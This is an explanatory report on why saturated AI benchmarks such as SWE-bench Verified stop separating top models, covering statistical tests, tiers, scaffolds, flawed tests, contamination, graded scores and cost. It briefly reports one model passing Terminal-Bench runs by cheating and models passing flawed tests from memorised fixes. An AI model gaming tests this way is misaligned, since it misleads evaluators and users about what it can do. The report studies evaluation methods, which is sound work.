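In *Compass and certificate*, Koyejo calls the 2019 result "a proof of possibility, not a theorem about benchmarks". The result shows that a ranking can survive one kind of change, a switch to a new and harder set of similar questions. Koyejo, a co-author of the saturation study, lists saturation and training aimed at the test among the things that can upset a ranking. The evidence from image classifiers supports trusting a ranking when models are several points apart, but gives little reason to trust it when they are within a few tenths of a point.

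### When saturation is good news

Saturation can also mean that models have mastered a task. On MNIST's test set of 10,000 images of handwritten digits, the best programs make about 13 errors, an accuracy of about 99.87%. Northcutt and colleagues found that about 15 of the labels (0.15%) were wrong. Almost nothing is left to measure, because programs can already read digits like these.

Akhtar and colleagues describe saturation as neutral in itself. It is good news if the benchmark validly tests a clearly defined skill and the top models have reached its true ceiling, but a problem if the test is too short or too narrow to reveal the models' remaining weaknesses. Two models that both score 99% may differ in how they handle unusual wording, or in whether they express doubt when they are wrong.

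A buyer whose work closely resembles the questions on a saturated benchmark can treat the top models as equally accurate and choose among them on price, speed and reliability. The benchmark is also still useful as a minimum standard. A new model that scores 90% where its rivals score 99% has a serious problem, and a few hundred questions are enough to reveal it. Developers who want to know which of the leading models is best need a harder test.

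## What did the SWE-bench Verified ranking still show in 2026?

In 2026, the official SWE-bench Verified ranking could still separate the best coding systems from clearly weaker ones, but it could not order adjacent systems. The top two had each solved 396 of the 500 tasks, and none of the 29 adjacent pairs in the top thirty differed significantly. The ranking also had no entries from after 2025. On another list that included newer models, the best score had reached 97% by September, and the top three were also too close to separate.

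### How the benchmark works

Each task starts from a real issue, such as a bug report, filed about an open-source Python project. The system receives the issue text and the code from before the fix, and has to write a patch, a set of changes to the code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two sets of hidden tests used to check the patch. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. Tests in the second set already passed and must still pass, to confirm that the patch broke nothing else. A task counts as solved only if every test passes.

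The developers who fixed each issue wrote most of its tests to check their own fix. As a result, some tests in the first version of the benchmark, from 2023, rejected correct patches. Some issue descriptions were also too vague to work from. In 2024, OpenAI had 1,699 of the tasks reviewed by three experts each and kept 500, which became SWE-bench Verified.

### The leaders solve the same tasks

The benchmark's maintainers publish which tasks each submission solved. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used these records in *Coding Agents Have Converged* to audit 254 submissions on four versions of SWE-bench, including 134 on Verified, without running any models.

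They define the effective size of a benchmark, for a given set of systems, as the number of tasks that at least one system solves and at least one fails. The other tasks add the same amount to every score, so they don't affect the ranking. For two systems, the effective size is the number of discordant tasks.

| Systems compared | Solved by all | Solved by none | Effective size |
|---|---|---|---|
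| Top 2 | 378 | 86 | 36 |
| Top 5 | 334 | 60 | 106 |
| Top 10 | 285 | 51 | 164 |
| Top 20 | 250 | 41 | 209 |
| Top 50 | 146 | 35 | 319 |
| All 134 | – | – | about 470 |

Adding a system to a set never lowers its effective size, so part of the growth down the table would appear on any benchmark. Comparing sets with the same number of systems is fairer. The top ten systems have an effective size of 33% of the tasks on Verified, 54% on the 299-task Lite version and 52% on the full 2,294-task Test version. A low figure can also mean that a benchmark is too hard for the systems tested. The ten best Verified submissions from 2023 had an effective size of only 6%, presumably because those early systems failed almost every task.

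Tasks that can't separate the leaders may still separate other systems well. When Liu and colleagues fitted an item response model to all 134 submissions, the 336 tasks on which the top ten all agree had a higher average discrimination than the other 164 (2.52 against 1.82). Those 336 tasks separate the strong systems of 2025 from the weak ones of 2023 very well. The full benchmark gave 2.3 times as much information about a middling system as about one in the top ten.

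The second measure is nesting, the share of the weaker system's solved tasks that the stronger one also solves:

nesting = (tasks both solve) / (tasks the weaker solves)

Nesting is the share of the weaker system's solved tasks that the stronger system also solved. If the stronger system's successes fell on tasks at random, nesting would equal its score. Among the 16 systems that solved at least 370 tasks, the median nesting is 0.935, compared with 0.774 expected by chance. Combining systems therefore gains little. The best single system solves 396 tasks, the top two together solve 414, and the top ten together solve 449.

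Any benchmark that mixes easy and hard tasks produces nesting, because a weaker system mostly solves the easy tasks and a stronger system solves those too. The nesting therefore doesn't show that the leading systems work in similar ways.

Liu and colleagues also blame nesting for the benchmark's failure to rank the leaders, and here I think the argument needs turning round.

For a fixed gap, more nesting makes two systems easier to separate, because a larger share of their disagreements favors the stronger one. If one system solved everything its rival solved, a lead of six tasks would be significant. At the typical nesting, however, a system with 390 solved tasks and one with 380 share about 355, which leaves 35 tasks that only the stronger one solves and 25 that only the weaker one does. With 60 disagreements, the stronger system needs a lead of 18 tasks, or 3.6 points, to be significantly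 better, so its lead of 10 tasks is not significant.

### Neighbours in the ranking

Liu and colleagues ran the exact McNemar test on every pair of neighbouring systems in the top thirty. The median gap was one task, the median number of tasks that only one of the two systems solved was 61, and the smallest p-value was 0.545. Comparing systems up to five places apart gave no significant difference either. The table shows the same test on all four versions.

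| Version | Tasks | Systems | First to last | Average gap between neighbours | Significant pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | 500 | 30 | 8.8 points | 0.3 points | 0 of 29 |
| Lite | 299 | 30 | 21.1 | 0.7 | 0 of 29 |
| Multimodal | 301 | 12 | 18.3 | 1.7 | 0 of 11 |
| Test | 2,294 | 24 | 52.4 | 2.3 | 14 of 23 |

The Test version separates most neighbouring systems partly because it has more tasks, but also because its 24 systems range from solving 0.2% of the tasks to solving 52.6%. The result shows that the method can find differences where they exist, but not that 2,294 tasks would be enough to rank the leaders on Verified.

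Liu and colleagues estimate that separating those leaders would take far more tasks, about 26,000 of the same kind before a typical gap among the top ten became significant. Even then, a test would detect such a gap only about half the time, and 80% power would take about 53,000 tasks. Deleting the tasks on which the leaders agree doesn't help, because the paired test already ignores them. When Liu and colleagues rescored the top thirty on only the 209 tasks that separate the top twenty, the spread grew from 8.8 to 18.7 points, but still no pair differed significantly.

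Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, reached a similar result with a different test, which compares all pairs at once and limits the chance of any false difference to 5%. The top ten on Verified spanned 19.2 points in September 2024. By September 2026 they spanned 3.6, and the largest gap between adjacent systems was 1.4. The test can detect a difference of about 6.3 points with 80% power, so it had little chance of detecting any difference within the 2026 top ten. An ordinary paired test on two systems that disagree on 61 tasks would detect a difference of about 4.4 points, which is also more than the top ten's span.

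### Tied does not mean equal

None of this shows that neighbouring systems are equally good. The two leaders have identical scores, but each solves 18 tasks that the other fails. The difference between them has a standard error of 1.2 points and a 90% interval from about −2 to 2 points. A buyer who ignores differences of up to 2 points can treat them as equivalent, but a buyer with a margin of 1 point cannot. A typical pair of neighbours is one task apart, with 61 tasks that only one of them solves, and the interval runs from −2.4 to 2.8 points. The true difference could be larger than the gaps that separate most of the top ten.

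Both papers therefore replace ranks with tiers. A tester walks down the list and puts each system in the leader's tier until one is significantly worse than the leader. That system then leads the next tier. Liu and colleagues get three tiers in the top thirty:

| Tier | Tasks solved | Systems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 382 to 396 | 8 |
| 2 | 362 to 378 | 12 |
| 3 | 352 to 359 | 10 |

A tier boundary doesn't necessarily mark a jump in ability. The last system in the first tier solved 382 tasks and the first system in the second tier solved 378, which is not a significant difference. They are in different tiers because only the system that solved 378 is significantly worse than the leader. Two systems in the same tier can also differ significantly from each other even though neither differs significantly from the leader. Liu and colleagues checked for this, and it did not change the grouping in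 their data.

The tiers depend heavily on the correction for multiple comparisons. With Holm-corrected p-values, the three tiers become two, of 19 and 11 systems. Under Dong and colleagues' test, the first tier of the top thirty has 23 systems. Even their finding that the top ten form one tier is shaky, because the top ten split into two tiers in 59% of random redraws of the tasks. This instability is to be expected, since the top ten span 3.6 points, which is about the lead a system needs for significance.

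Being "in the top tier" therefore means only that a system was not significantly worse than the leader on these tasks under this test. With fewer tasks, more systems would qualify. Saying that two systems are in different tiers is a stronger claim, provided that the lower one is significantly worse than the higher one and not just worse than the leader. Of the 435 pairs in the top thirty, 194 differ significantly before correction and 41 after it. These 41 differences are the most reliable information in the ranking.

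### One model, many scores

A submission consists of a model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and files and decides when it stops. Claude 3.5 Sonnet appears on the official list with nine scaffolds, and its results range from 168 to 317 solved tasks, a difference of 29.8 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4's results vary by 99 tasks across eight scaffolds. For models with at least two scaffolds, the median range is 15.6 percentage points, nearly twice the spread of the top thirty submissions.

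These figures can't show that the scaffold caused the differences. Teams choose a model and a scaffold together, some put in more work than others, and only 61 of the 134 submissions name their model in a usable form. Scaffolds also change. Three submissions that used the same scaffold from the software company EPAM and the same Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 198, 277 and 314 tasks. Liu and colleagues also fitted a formula that adds a fixed effect for the scaffold to one for the model. It explained 98.9% of the variation, but it has 16 adjustable numbers for only 20 scores, so a good fit was almost guaranteed.

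The more convincing evidence is that the order of scaffolds depends on the model. EPAM's scaffold solved 95 more tasks than the SWE-agent scaffold with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 51 more with Claude Sonnet 4. Against a third scaffold, Agentless, the winner changed when the model changed from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-4o. Six of nine such comparisons remained significant after correction. Readers therefore can't recover a ranking of models by subtracting a fixed amount for the scaffold.

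Testers can avoid the problem by running every model in the same scaffold. The maintainers of SWE-bench do this in a separate "Bash Only" list, where each model gets only a command line. The choice of common scaffold still affects the scores. Scores on Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page improved significantly in February 2026, when the research group upgraded its scaffold, computing environments and token limits. A simple scaffold doesn't always lower scores. In *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a page by the testing company Vals AI, GPT-5.5 solved 82.6% of the tasks with a minimal scaffold and 76.4% with Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool.

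### Tests that accept wrong patches

The tests also let some wrong patches pass. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) looked for such patches. One task asks for a change to how the web framework Django gives a password to a database program. The password has to be converted to text first, but the original test uses only a password that is already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed.

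Yu and colleagues used language models to write extra tests. The models first write tests for lines of code near the fix that no existing test runs. They then write subtly wrong patches that pass all the tests, and write more tests to catch them. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 previously passing patches from the top thirty agents. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth.

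The new tests also have flaws. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that the team had to revise or remove added tests on 53 of the 500 tasks because those tests required behaviour specific to the reference patch, the developers' original fix. Some of the 2,184 rejected patches may therefore still be correct.

Dong and colleagues found that stronger tests reordered neighbouring agents about as much as deleting passes at random did, so a fall from first to fifth doesn't prove that weak tests had hidden the true order of neighbours. The stronger tests rejected 17.7% of the median agent's passing patches, and the share varied between agents by about 2 points more than chance would explain. Neighbours are typically only 0.2 to 0.4 points apart, so any disturbance of this size would scramble their order. Correcting the results reversed 8 of the 18 neighbouring pairs that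 had not been tied. Deleting the same share of each agent's passes at random also reversed about 8 pairs, with a 95% range of 4 to 11.

The correction did matter for larger differences, cutting the first tier of the top thirty from 23 agents to five. Among the 18 agents that dropped out of that tier, only one of the 153 pairs differed significantly. Better tests can therefore give a buyer more information about which group an agent belongs to, even though they can't settle the order within the group.

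A project may reject code that passes even a good test. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation group METR asked four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 AI-written patches without knowing who had written them. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes and accepted only 68% of them, although the projects had adopted them all, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. Even after this adjustment, the acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points lower than the benchmark scores, and about half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been accepted.

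The reasons for rejecting the patches ranged from poor style to breaking other code or not fixing the issue. METR doesn't consider the rejections a limit on what the models can do, because the models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would revise the patch. The newest of the five models was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so newer ones may do better. The study also found that models with similar test scores can fail in different ways, which the ranking doesn't show. For example, GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Claude models.

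### Tests that reject correct patches

OpenAI's audit looked for the opposite mistake. It covered 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each. They found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 tasks, the tests required implementation details that a correct patch need not have. One test imports a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the issue, so a correct patch that uses another name fails. In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for features missing from the description, and the other seven had various problems.

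The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which it chose because a strong model struggled with them. The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark, and there may be more among the 362 that OpenAI didn't audit.

It is less clear how many correct patches the tests reject because of these flaws. METR's maintainers also reviewed 31 patches, covering 27 tasks, that had failed the tests, and found a valid patch for only one task. The sample is small (the Wilson interval for this share is about 1% to 18%), and maintainers require more than correctness. Still, the result suggests that most failures, at least in those three projects, were real.

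OpenAI's second concern was contamination, meaning that a model has seen the tasks or their solutions during training, since all the issues and fixes are public. When OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about the tasks, each could reproduce parts of the original fix or the exact wording of some descriptions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered nearly impossible. For one of these tasks, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't ask for, and the model's reasoning included the detail that Django had added it around version 4.1.

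Contamination and flawed tests make each other worse. A model that remembers the original fix can pass a flawed test by supplying the arbitrary name it requires, while a model that works out its own correct solution may fail. OpenAI stopped publishing its scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor. It later estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the successor's tasks were also broken, and withdrew the recommendation.

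Anthropic agrees that there is some memorisation but disputes that it explains the gains. Its April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview gives the model a score of 93.9%, compared with 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6. A Claude model compared every patch with the reference and estimated how likely the patch was to be memorised. At the main setting, Anthropic removed 8% to 15% of the tasks from each of three versions of SWE-bench, and the new model's lead shrank by at most 3.5 points. The new model also stayed ahead at every other setting.

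That is good evidence that memorisation does not account for most of a 13-point lead. It doesn't show the same for small leads, since 3.5 points is about the spread of the official top ten. The check also looks for patches that resemble the reference, so it could miss a model that has memorised only a parameter's name and writes the rest itself.

### Was 80% a ceiling?

In the six months before OpenAI published its audit in February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, which looked like a ceiling. The 82 flawed tasks the audit found could explain this, because if no correct patch could pass them, a model without inside knowledge could score at most 83.6%.

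There was already evidence against this. Dong and colleagues note that the official top ten together solve 91% of the tasks, so at least that many are possible to pass. Liu and colleagues count 449 solved tasks, or 90%, on a slightly earlier copy of the ranking. Human annotators had expected a third of the 51 tasks that none of their top ten solved to take more than an hour, compared with 9% of all tasks, so some of the failures were probably due to difficulty. But annotators had expected 14% of the 51 to take less than 15 minutes, and the tests for those tasks may well be flawed.

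Newer models then ended what Akhtar and colleagues would call the benchmark's stagnation near 80%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) from June reports 95.5% for Claude Mythos 5. By September, Claude Opus 5 had solved 97.0% on Vals AI's list, where nearly all models use the same scaffold.

Claude Opus 5 solved 485 tasks, but only 418 lie outside the 82 that OpenAI judged flawed, so it must have passed at least 67 of the flawed ones, unless Vals AI's tests differ from those that OpenAI audited. As with wrong answer keys, the models may have remembered what the developers wanted or guessed it, here from the surrounding code. A score of 97% therefore doesn't prove that a model can fix 97% of such issues.

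The top three models on Vals AI's list solved 485, 482 and 481 of the 500 tasks. The gaps between them are not significant, because the exact McNemar test requires a lead of at least six tasks. The next four models solved 475 to 478, and whether they are significantly worse than the leader, Claude Opus 5, depends on which tasks they failed. Kimi K3, in eighth place with 467, is significantly worse than Claude Opus 5 even if the two share no failures (p = 0.014, before any correction for multiple comparisons). The first tier, made up of models not significantly worse than the leader, therefore has between three and seven models.

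Vals AI considers the benchmark saturated and has stopped running it on new models. Besides the scores, its last list still gives buyers one useful figure, the cost per task. DeepSeek V4 Pro, in second place, cost $0.10 per task, and Claude Opus 5 cost $1.29.

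## What can be measured when scores bunch at the top?

When the best models' scores bunch together, testers can still measure how far each model gets beyond the pass mark and what each task costs. More questions, harder questions or repeated runs may also separate the models, but each works only for a particular cause of the bunching.

### More questions and repeated runs

Adding questions helps when models really differ but the test is too small to distinguish the gap from chance, though it can be expensive. Liu and colleagues estimated that finding a typical gap among the leaders on SWE-bench Verified would take about 53,000 tasks. Running Claude Opus 5 once on that many tasks would cost about $68,000, based on its $1.29 per task in Vals AI's tests, and that excludes the work of writing the tasks.

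Repeated runs help when a model's own randomness causes much of the noise. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which has agents carry out 70 research tasks at a command line, the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) ran every task three times and measured 63% for GPT-6 Astra and 59% for Claude Opus 5.5. With one run per task, a score of 63% has a standard error of 5.8 points. If half of the variance came from randomness in the answers, three runs would lower that to 4.7 points, and more runs could not lower it below 4.1.

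### Harder questions

Harder questions help distinguish leading models that answer nearly everything correctly, because an answer reveals most about ability when it is hard to predict. Deleting easy questions does little to distinguish them. CritPt v2 has 70 research-level physics questions. Artificial Analysis dropped the 30 that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts, and scores models on the other 40, where GPT-6 Astra gets 72% and Claude Opus 5.5 gets 61%. If both can solve all 30 deleted questions, they would score 84% and 78% on the full set. Deletion widens the gap from about 6 points to 11, but the lead is 4.4 questions either way, and a paired test would give almost the same p-value. Deletion does save the cost of running the easy questions.

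A tester can also raise the pass mark and keep the same tasks. Dong and colleagues tried this on ALE-Bench, a set of 40 optimisation contests that humans have also entered. The contests have no single right answer, and each entry gets a score that the tester can compare with any pass mark.

The ten best models form three tiers when grouped by contest score. Dong and colleagues then counted each run as a pass if it reached the level of the median human contestant. Five models passed 39 of the 40 contests and all ten fell into one tier, although 47.8% of all runs had beaten the median human. Giving partial credit to runs below the median still left one tier, because the lost information was in the differences among scores above the pass mark.

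The test of higher pass marks split 141 models into 46 released by the end of 2025 and 95 released later. In the table, agreement is a rank correlation between the order a scoring rule gives the models and the order of their contest ratings, where 1 means the two orders are the same.

| Scoring rule | Tiers in the later top ten | Earlier models with zero on every task | Agreement, later models |
|---|---|---|---|
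| Pass if level with the median human | 1 | 9% | 0.91 |
| Pass if level with the contest winner | 2 | 89% | 0.61 |
| Pass mark tuned to separate earlier models | 1 | 0% | 0.81 |
| Six pass marks per task | 3 | 0% | 0.95 |
| Clipped log-ratio | 3 | 0% | 0.94 |

The winner's mark separates some of the newest models, but 89% of the earlier models and 73% of the later ones score zero. A single pass mark can only distinguish models whose ability is near it, so raising the mark shifts the range of ability it can distinguish without widening it. A real new version of a benchmark would also add new tasks, which this experiment leaves out.

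### A score with room above the reference

The clipped log-ratio in the last row is the rule that Dong and colleagues recommend. For each task it needs a measured quantity J, such as speed or a contest score, a baseline value, and the value that a good reference solution reaches:

score = G × min(3, max(0, log(J / J_base) / log(J_ref / J_base)))

G is 1 if the answer passes a strict check and 0 if it doesn't, so a fast program with wrong output scores 0. A run that matches the baseline scores 0, and one that matches the reference scores 1. Runs that beat the reference score higher, up to 3.

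Suppose the original program takes 80 seconds and the reference solution takes 20. The table lists scores for five correct programs, where J is each program's speed-up over the original.

| Running time | Speed-up | Pass or fail | Linear score | Clipped log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds | 0.8 | Fail | 0 | 0 |
| 40 seconds | 2 | Fail | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 20 seconds | 4 | Pass | 1 | 1 |
| 5 seconds | 16 | Pass | 5 | 2 |
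| 0.5 seconds | 160 | Pass | 53 | 3 (3.7 before the clip) |

With the logarithm, every halving of the running time earns half a point, whether from 80 seconds to 40 or from 10 to 5. Dong and colleagues derive the logarithm as the only form that meets two requirements: the unit of measurement must not affect the score, and the credits for two successive improvements must add up to the credit for the combined improvement.

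With the linear score, a few tasks can decide the ranking. On one ALE-Bench problem the contest scores span four orders of magnitude, and 5% of the tasks supply 79% of the linear score, compared with 11% of the log-ratio score. Clipping limits the effect of tasks with a weak reference. If an expert had made a program only 1.001 times as fast, a model that made it twice as fast would score almost 700 without the clip. Scoring each run by its percentile among other runs avoids such extremes, but adding or removing models then reverses up to a third of the pairwise rankings.

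### Where graded scores did not help

Dong and colleagues found a clear benefit only on ALE-Bench. They rescored four other benchmarks as well.

| Benchmark | Models | Runs that beat the reference | Top-ten tiers, pass or fail | Top-ten tiers, graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench | 145 | 47.8% | 1 | 3 |
| AlgoTune | 18 | 70.6% | 2 | 3 |
| SWE-fficiency | 7 | 36.3% | 4 | 4 |
| MLE-bench | 27 | 10.8% | 4 | 3 |
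| METR's tasks | 20 | 3.7% | 3 | – |

On METR's tasks, hardly any run beat the human reference, and the released scores are capped there, so there were no higher scores to credit. On MLE-bench, which takes its tasks from the data-science competition site Kaggle, pass-or-fail scoring already separated the leaders. The graded score made them harder to tell apart because a few extreme results in the competitions' metrics added noise.

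The method of averaging also matters. SWE-fficiency, a test of speeding up real software, has a continuous official score, but that score is a harmonic mean dominated by failed tasks, and it puts all seven models in one tier.

Even the ALE-Bench result is somewhat uncertain. With 40 contests, the count of three tiers depends on how the test is calibrated, although at least two tiers appeared in 99.6% of redraws of the contests.

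Many tasks, such as fixing a bug, also have no degrees of success to measure. Dong and colleagues read the tests of all 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and found that 18 compare a measured quantity with a threshold. They found no such tests in samples of 30 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, 30 from OSWorld-Verified (which tests using a computer's desktop) and 20 from τ²-bench (which simulates customer service). By the rule of three, the true share could be as high as 10% in each of the first two benchmarks and 15% in τ²-bench.

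### What tied models do differently

In one of those 18 Terminal-Bench tasks, an agent has to speed up a slow database query. The test measures the new query's running time, checks that it is below a limit, and discards the measurement. Dong and colleagues changed 13 such tests only by making them print the measured quantity. They then ran four models three times on each task, at a total cost of about $115.

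Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied on passes. On a task to speed up a portfolio calculation, all their runs passed, but Opus's median speed-up was 10.9 and the others' was 1.3, about the level of the reference solution. On a neural network recovery task, the models' median errors ranged from 0.016 to 0.60. Across all 13 tasks, 69% of the passing runs beat the reference.

These differences between tasks did not produce a reliable ranking. Passes alone separated three of the six pairs of models, and the printed quantities separated four. The extra pair, Opus and Gemini, could not be told apart when Dong and colleagues looked only at passing runs. Two runs that a fourth model, GPT-5.3-Codex, had passed by cheating also stood out in the printed quantities.

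### Cost as a separate axis

If two models are equally accurate, a better accuracy test won't separate them, but their costs may differ several-fold. In the public logs of Terminal-Bench 2.0, the top ten form one tier. Dong and colleagues could price four of the ten, and the median cost per run ranged from $0.44 to $2.47. The cheapest of the four used the model with the highest price per token, so a buyer who compared only token prices would have misjudged the costs.

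Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, used 21,024 posted prices from across the market to estimate that the price per token, at constant model quality, roughly halved each year over 2025 and 2026. But the price per completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps, used enough extra tokens to cancel the savings.

Artificial Analysis has reported cost, time and output tokens per task since June 2026. Its Intelligence Index is a weighted average of nine benchmarks. When version 5 launched in October, the three best models differed far more in price than in score.

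| Model at its maximum effort setting | Index | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | $10.04 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57 | $6.24 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 55 | $1.27 |

The effort setting, which controls how long a model works on a problem, matters even more. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 at low effort, at a cost of $0.98 per task. This differs from its score at another setting by 23 points, nearly eight times the gap between first and third place.

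A single score that combines quality and cost depends on how much weight cost gets. On ALE-Bench, Dong and colleagues found that 129 of 137 pairs of neighbours in the ranking swapped places when they raised the weight on cost from 0.5 to 2. A composite score also correlated negatively with the models' contest ratings (−0.35 among the later models), so it ranked them mostly by cheapness. Reporting quality and cost in separate columns avoids this, and a buyer can rule out any model that another one beats on both.

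### The price of a new benchmark

When a new benchmark replaces a saturated one, its results can't be compared directly with older results. Dong and colleagues reviewed 57 reports that seven AI companies published with their flagship models between 2024 and 2026. Only a third of the results on agent tasks were comparable with those of the same company's previous flagship, meaning that both used the same benchmark, version, subset of tasks and supporting software. For the other two-thirds, readers can't tell from the reports how much the company's models improved.

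Testers can restore the link between scores on the two versions by running some of the same models on both. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) explains that school examiners link tests through shared questions or shared pupils, and that models make good shared test takers because they can complete every version.

Suppose three reference models score 90%, 80% and 70% on an old version of a benchmark and 75%, 57% and 44% on a harder new one. Each model's odds of a right answer have fallen to a third of what they were, for example from 9 to 1 to 3 to 1. A newer model that scores 85% on the new version has odds of 5.67 to 1, which correspond to 17 to 1 on the old version, or 94.4%. A rival that scores 88% would correspond to 95.7%. The gap between them is 3 points on the new version but 1.2 points on the old, so a buyer with a 2-point margin would have to decide which version the margin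 applies to.

Dong and colleagues used only three reference agents to link an easier and a harder half of the ALE-Bench contests. Their accuracy came within 1 to 3 points of what they got by re-running every old model.

The calculation assumes that the new version shifts all models by the same amount, which is not always true. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) compares seven systems on versions 1.0 and 1.1 of this measure and finds larger differences between them on version 1.1. If one model's time horizon were 16 times another's on version 1.0, it would be about 28 times as long on version 1.1 (95% interval 17 to 47). A tester whose reference models were similar in ability would not notice this change. The paper recommends choosing reference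 models in advance, from the whole range of scores and from several model families.

*JP-TL-Bench* (2026), a test of translation between Japanese and English, compares every new model with a frozen set of 20 models, including both strong and weak ones. Scores stay comparable when the maintainers fix data errors, but not when they switch to a new set.

The scale can also shift when a developer updates an AI judge, such as the one JP-TL-Bench uses. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) tested three families of judge. In all three, rankings from the old and new versions agreed less with each other than rankings from two runs of either version did. Some of the disagreement between versions was ordinary noise, especially for the old Mistral judge, whose two runs had a rank correlation of only 0.34.

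### How a live index copes

Artificial Analysis revised its index repeatedly in 2026. The leader's score went up and down, because the tests changed as well as the models.

| Version | Month | Main change | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | January | Dropped MMLU-Pro, LiveCodeBench and AIME 2025 | GPT-5.2, 50 |
| 4.1 | June | Dropped IFBench as saturated | Claude Fable 5, 60 |
| 4.1.1 | August | Changed the models that grade answers | Claude Opus 5, 63 |
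| 4.2 and 4.3 | September | Dropped GPQA Diamond as saturated, brought in a harder Terminal-Bench | Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, 53 |
| 5.0 | October | Dropped three tests, added two, upgraded three | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 |

The best score under the version before 4.0 was 73, according to The Decoder's report on the release of 4.0. Claude Opus 5 scored 63 in August and 51 in September. A reader who followed only the top score would conclude that AI got worse in January and again in September. Raschka (2026), who maintains an online gallery of model designs, therefore stores scores from different versions in separate fields and ranks models only within one version.

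Artificial Analysis has to trade the stability of its index against its usefulness. It wrote in September that it had held back updates to keep the index steady through several major launches, then decided it could not wait until version 5 to update it. The share of the index based on private questions or answers rose from 20% in version 4.1 to 60% in version 5, which makes it harder for developers to train on the test.

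The revisions also widened the gaps. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol was within one point of Claude Fable 5, and Kimi K3 was within three. In September, under version 4.3, the gaps were three and six. Some of the widening may reflect real differences that the easier tests hid. But most of the tests in version 5 are short, which adds noise to its scores. A rough calculation from the question counts and scores gives Claude Opus 5.5's index a standard error of about 1.5 points, leaving out one test that uses ratings instead of pass rates. Repeated runs lower this a little. If two models' results were independent, the gap between them would have a standard error of about 2 points. Opus's one-point lead over GPT-6 Astra is well within that, and its three-point lead over GPT-6.1 Sol is borderline.

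Artificial Analysis launched the Progress Index alongside version 5, using item response theory to place models released years apart on one scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index from Epoch AI does the same. Epoch's *Methodology* describes estimating each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together from overlapping results. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a framework of this kind, built because most benchmarks saturate within months or years.

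Such scales are safer for ordering models than for measuring the distance between them. Zhu built a similar scale and then removed the benchmarks that developers might have trained on. The order of the models hardly changed (a correlation of 0.998), but the estimated yearly fall in prices, which depends on the distances, changed by 0.49 log points, or two-thirds of the original estimate.

### What the average hides

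An average can rank a model first even if it is never the best on any single data set. Tschalzev, Lüdtke and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Lost in Aggregation* using TabArena, a benchmark of 27 models that make predictions from tables of data. They added an imaginary model that came sixth on each of the 51 data sets, and it took first place by average rank and by Elo, a rating system borrowed from chess. Another imaginary model came first on more than half of the data sets and last on the rest, but it missed the top ten on four of the five main measures.

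Real models show the same pattern. RealMLP ranked first when TabArena came out because it rarely did badly, though it matched the best performance on only two data sets. Nine of the 27 models were each significantly better than every rival on at least one data set. Tschalzev and colleagues treat models as equal when a test finds no significant difference, which they admit is not strictly valid.

The Intelligence Index covers language models, but its total hides similar contrasts. At the launch of version 5, six different models led at least one of its nine tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 12 points behind the leader overall but first on Terminal-Bench 4.0, with 67%. That test has only 66 tasks, so a narrow lead on it may be luck. In Raschka's gallery, Mistral Large 4 has a total of 26.0, made up of 40.6 for knowledge work, 31.7 for general knowledge, 18.9 for coding and 13.0 for science. A company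 that wants help with documents should look at the knowledge work score instead of the total, and one that wants a coding agent should look at the coding score.

### Is the new gap large enough to matter?

A finer measure can rank models that were tied without revealing a difference users would care about. On ALE-Bench, the clipped log-ratio produced three tiers where the median-human pass mark produced one. But its ranking agreed with the contest ratings only 0.02 better than the pass mark's did (95% interval for the improvement: −0.002 to 0.05). The log-ratio is better at detecting differences among the leaders, but its ranking of all the models is much the same.

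Graded scores also need their own practical margin, which is hard to set on the averaged score because the same gap means different things on different tasks. If the reference solution is 4 times as fast as the baseline, a lead of 0.1 in the clipped log-ratio means a program that runs 15% faster. If the reference is only 1.2 times as fast, the same lead means 2% faster. A buyer can set a margin more easily on the raw quantity. A speed-up of 1.3 cuts an hour-long calculation to 46 minutes, and a speed-up of 10.9 cuts it to five and a half. That difference matters a lot to a firm that repeats the calculation all day, but very little to somebody who runs it once overnight.

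If the index's points were percentage points of tasks done correctly, Claude Opus 5.5 would complete three more tasks in every hundred than GPT-6.1 Sol, at an extra cost of $8.77 per task. Each additional success would cost about $290. A law firm might pay that to avoid a botched contract, but the company that pays a clerk $0.50 to correct a form would not.
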